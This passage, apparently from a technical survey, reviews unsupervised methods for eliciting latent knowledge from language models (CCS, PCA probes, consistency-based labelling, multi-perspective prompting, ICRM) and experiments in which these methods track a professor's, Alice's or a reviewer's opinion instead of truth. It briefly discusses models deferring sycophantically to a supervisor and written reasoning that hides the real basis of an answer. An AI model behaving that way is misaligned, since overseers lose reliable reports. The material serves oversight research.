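| Probe's output | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
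|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Fairly sure of "no" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sure that both are true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, so training can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues used the reading with the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe a way that could, in principle, identify the "true" end without labels.

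"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten datasets. Averaged over five of the models, excluding one that had been trained on most of those datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%.

One result suggested that CCS could recover correct answers from a model even when the model's own outputs are wrong. When the prompt began with incorrectly answered questions, the direct accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, a prefix of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the drop may have been caused by the unfamiliar format rather than the false answers.

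A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), did almost as well without the consistency loss. PCA finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and using that direction as the probe gave 70.1% accuracy. Burns, Ye and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature, measuring salience by variance. The result also means that most of the accuracy came from comparing paired statements, and that requiring consistency added only about one percentage point.

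### Any concept can pass the test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, for instance whether a question has an even number of words. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Its loss is

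$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0 + 0,$$

because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always zero. No probe can have a lower loss. They also proved that reversing a probe's answers on any chosen set of questions leaves its loss unchanged. That proof uses a corrected version of the loss, since the original slightly favours low probabilities.

On the hundred answers, a probe for truth and a probe for the reviewer's acceptance can therefore both have zero loss, so consistency alone does not favor either one. When the reviewer's marks were the labels, the acceptance probe fit ten more answers than the truth probe.

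The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. A linear probe can't express most properties of a question, and among those it can express, the one it learns depends on what the model represents most prominently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added other features to the prompts to see what the probes would learn.

They began with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and a clustering method mostly separated the two added words instead, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

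Another version added a sentence stating whether a character named Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles the later weak-to-strong experiment in which every question included a supervisor's verdict and the students learned to copy it. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may not represent Alice's beliefs and could instead detect whether the word at the end of the statement matches the one Alice used. In a model finetuned to follow instructions, the effect appeared only when Alice's opinion was repeated several times.

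In the most realistic version, the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice classified texts by topic but gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't include her opinion of the text being classified. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while PCA and clustering still gave the right topic most of the time. CCS can therefore find what a particular person would say even if the prompt doesn't state it, which is the proxy that matters for the reviewer's marks.

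Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have the same problem. Powerful models will probably represent many people's beliefs, since that helps to predict what those people write, and those beliefs also tend to be consistent under negation and rewording. This argument is not conclusive, because people do contradict themselves. The consistency penalty in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is meant to exploit subtler patterns in human error. But most reviewers would pass a test that only checks that they don't accept both a claim and its negation.

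### When the prompt names the less salient concept

Despite these objections, methods that use consistency have worked well on standard tasks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe an algorithm that labels a dataset without human help by searching for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The results were competitive with training on human labels on tasks covering common misconceptions, mathematics and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, report that a simpler method closes 83–100% of the performance gap between asking a model directly and prompting it with many correctly labelled examples. They warn that such methods may fail where people hold false beliefs that are consistent and salient.

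Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this concern. They argue that the usual datasets are too easy because they often contain nothing more salient than truth, so they built datasets that do. For these tests they used Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model without further training as an assistant, and had it judge claims without writing out any reasoning. They compared these methods:

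| Method | How it works | Correct labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compare the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Add example claims with the model's own labels, relabel them, and repeat | None |
| CCS or PCA probe | Search the activations of paired statements | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Train a probe on simple claims about which number is larger | Easy claims |
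| Mixed probe | Add the CCS loss on hard claims to the ordinary loss on easy ones | Easy claims |
| Ensemble | Combine many random probes or principal components | None, or easy claims |

They also included random baselines, along with prompts and probes that used correct labels for the hard claims, to show what was achievable.

In the first test, the model had to judge which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The experimenters added a distracting feature to one of the solutions at random, so the feature didn't help identify the correct one.

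| Added feature | What changed | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt reported that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | One solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

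A method that had found truth should have ignored all three features. Most methods handled odd punctuation but not the professor's opinion, which is much more like the proxy in weak supervision.

In two other tests, the competing concept was already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and for political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method still matched the political labels better, except ensembles of PCA components, which matched the accuracy labels better.

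Civil Comments contains reader comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. For those methods, naming the intended concept in the prompt was therefore not enough to elicit it. Naming it usually helped in the Redwood Research experiments, but those also finetuned the model on labelled examples.

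Canavan and colleagues suggest that these results arose because political leaning is more salient to the model than accuracy. This is plausible, but the argument is circular because they inferred salience from which concept the methods found and didn't measure it separately. Alternatively, an 8-billion-parameter model may encode more information about how politicians talk than about whether their claims are true.

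The tests were in one way easier for the unsupervised probes than real use would be, because the experimenters used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true" and chose the layer of the network where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems.

They also varied the share of correct solutions in the unlabelled training data. In the earlier one-coordinate example, if every "Yes" statement were true, the average would be 6, and subtracting it would remove the information about truth. CCS and PCA did get worse when all the training solutions were correct but, surprisingly, did as well as before, or better, when all were incorrect.

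Canavan and colleagues also tested the larger Llama 3.1 70B on a dataset that mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A good method would give the value judgements scores near the middle of its scale. They measured how much of the total variance in the scores came from the mathematics problems. A share of 50% would mean that a method's scores had the same distribution on both kinds of claim, and every method that lacked correct labels for the hard claims stayed below 60%. According to their summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. A political outlook can be very consistent, so it easily passes a consistency test.

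### Do ensembles and easy labels help?

Canavan and colleagues had two ideas for improving these methods. An ensemble of many probes might include the right concept even if the most salient one is wrong. And if a method finds several concepts in the hard data, correct labels for easy claims might show which to keep.

They built ensembles from 128 or 256 probes or components and weighted them in two ways. Consensus weighting goes through the probes one by one and gives each a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples. Otherwise the probe gets a weight of −1, which reverses its answers. RAVEN similarly favors supervisors that agree with the majority, and both methods have the same weakness. If most of the probes partly track the professor's opinion, the ensemble will too.

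The other approach weights each probe by how well it ranks easy claims. With $A_i$ for the probability that probe $i$ ranks a random true claim above a random false one, its weight is proportional to

$$e^{(A_i-0.5)/0.1}.$$

A probe with $A_i=0.9$ gets about 55 times the weight of one that guesses.

PCA ensembles avoided the political proxy on LIAR but not the toxicity proxy on Civil Comments. Ensembles and mixed probes sometimes beat the older methods, but not reliably. An earlier proposal to group similar activations before normalizing them did not appreciably improve results on the problems that included the professor's opinion.

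Labels on easy claims can rule out a concept only if the concept gets some of those claims wrong. They would rule out political leaning, which doesn't predict which of two numbers is larger. But a professor, or the reviewer with the hundred answers, would get nearly all such claims right. So "the reviewer would accept it" fits the easy labels as well as truth does, and consistency on the hard claims doesn't distinguish the two either.

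Canavan and colleagues point out that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the ones they studied. Their results are a reason to worry about such losses when a proxy is salient, but they don't show how weak-to-strong training would perform, because the study didn't test any method that finetunes the model. A trainer who relied on any of these methods without correct labels might not notice a failure until it caused serious harm.

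### Asking the same question from several perspectives

Lopez-Paz proposes a different consistency test, which compares a model's written answers instead of its activations. The proposal treats the context in which someone asks a question as an environment. A context might be a persona, an academic discipline, a framing or a language. The procedure is:

1. Start with a question.
2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change its answer, and use its suggestions as contexts.
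3. Have the model answer the question in each context, with its reasoning if possible.
4. Show the model all these answers and ask what is invariant across them.
5. Optionally, finetune the model on the question and the shared answer.

If the answers share nothing, the model should abstain. In Lopez-Paz's example, a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist consider a patient's symptoms. They might suggest different diseases but all recommend the same blood test, and that recommendation would be the shared answer. With too many contexts, the only shared answer could be something vacuous, such as "see a doctor".

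The usual alternative is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples many answers to one fixed prompt and keeps the most common. As *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* explains, its formal definition (2025) makes the winner an estimate of the answer the model is most likely to give:

$$a^\star = \arg\max_a P(a \mid q).$$

Voting can improve accuracy a great deal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a rise from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems for PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with 40 samples per problem. Voting can work even if the model is usually wrong. If 30% of the samples give the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over seven wrong ones, the right answer wins. But if half the samples instead repeat the same misconception, the misconception wins, and taking more samples makes that more certain.

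Changing the context could help with errors that depend on the prompt. Suppose a model has one typical answer in each of three contexts, and voting uses only the first:

| Typical answers in the three contexts | Majority vote in the first context | Answer shared by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | Right | Right |
| Wrong, right, right | Wrong | None, so the model abstains |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong (the same error) | Wrong | Wrong |

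The proposal has an advantage in the second row. CCS keeps Alice's opinion in both statements of a pair, so a probe can rely on it without being inconsistent. If the contexts attributed different opinions to Alice, a model that repeated her opinion would change its answer. The same approach might catch a model that defers to the professor in the mathematics problems, if one of the contexts changes what the professor said.

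The third row shows the limit that Lopez-Paz acknowledges. Comparing one model's answers across contexts can't reveal an error that is present throughout its training corpus. A model that has learned to predict a reviewer's marks might also give the reviewer's verdict in every context, and the last step would reinforce that verdict.

The proposal also assumes that written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. In Lopez-Paz's example, a model writes that it doesn't recognize a bird and calls it a waterbird because there is water behind it, so a reader can see the proxy. If the model had relied on the water but written about the bird's beak, comparing its reasoning across contexts could make the wrong answer look well supported.

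In practice, Lopez-Paz's fourth step may differ little from voting. *PoTRE* (2026) takes a majority vote over long financial answers by giving a language model 16 of them and asking for the most common conclusion. In Lopez-Paz's step, a model also compares a set of answers, but its task is to find what they all share, and the answers come from different contexts.

Lopez-Paz's proposal is a sketch and includes no experiments. No published test of the full procedure appears to exist, but *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) provides some related evidence. Three language models compared stories under 31 personas, ten times per persona for each item. Accuracy was higher on items that the personas answered more consistently, with a correlation of 0.61. But this relationship came mainly from some items being easier than others, and the personas had little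 effect on it. The result supports using disagreement as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that changing the persona reveals errors that repeated sampling would miss.

### Using context to adapt

The idea that context can serve as an environment comes from an earlier paper that Lopez-Paz co-wrote. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, train a model to predict each label from the current input and earlier, unlabelled inputs from the same environment:

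$$\hat y_i = h(x_i;\; x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

In-context risk minimization (ICRM) gives the model a sequence of examples from one environment in each training step. In a new environment, the model can then use the inputs it has already seen there to infer what kind of environment it is. Similarly, someone reading a stranger's handwriting can use earlier letters to make out a later one.

The 2026 proposal discards whatever changes with the context, while ICRM adapts its predictions to the context. Gupta and colleagues argue that adapting can also reveal a stable relation. Suppose a field's crop depends on its own rainfall and on the average temperature of its region. A model given one field at a time may use that field's temperature as a substitute for the regional average, and so give rainfall the wrong weight. If it can estimate the average from other fields in the region, it can learn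 a rule that holds in every region.

They tested ICRM on four image datasets. The table gives average accuracy in new environments. For the last column, the training sequences mixed examples from different environments.

| Dataset | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 context images | ICRM trained on mixed sequences, 100 context images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting by new writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
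| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Tumours in scans from new hospitals | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Corrupted photographs | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

Only the first two rows clearly support the idea that context reveals the environment. On those datasets, ICRM needed context to beat ERM, and it did worse when the training sequences mixed environments. On the tumour scans and corrupted photographs, ICRM achieved nearly all of its improvement without any context, and mixing the environments made almost no difference, so something else about the training must have helped. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these results.

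ICRM also doesn't correct a supervisor's errors. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, its predictions approach the best possible ones for the current environment as the context grows. If the labels are a reviewer's marks, the best predictions match those marks. If a historian marks the history answers and a chemist marks the chemistry answers, a few earlier answers would be enough for the model to identify whose marks to predict. Gupta and colleagues warn that in-context learners might focus on harmful spurious correlations that predict well in certain environments.
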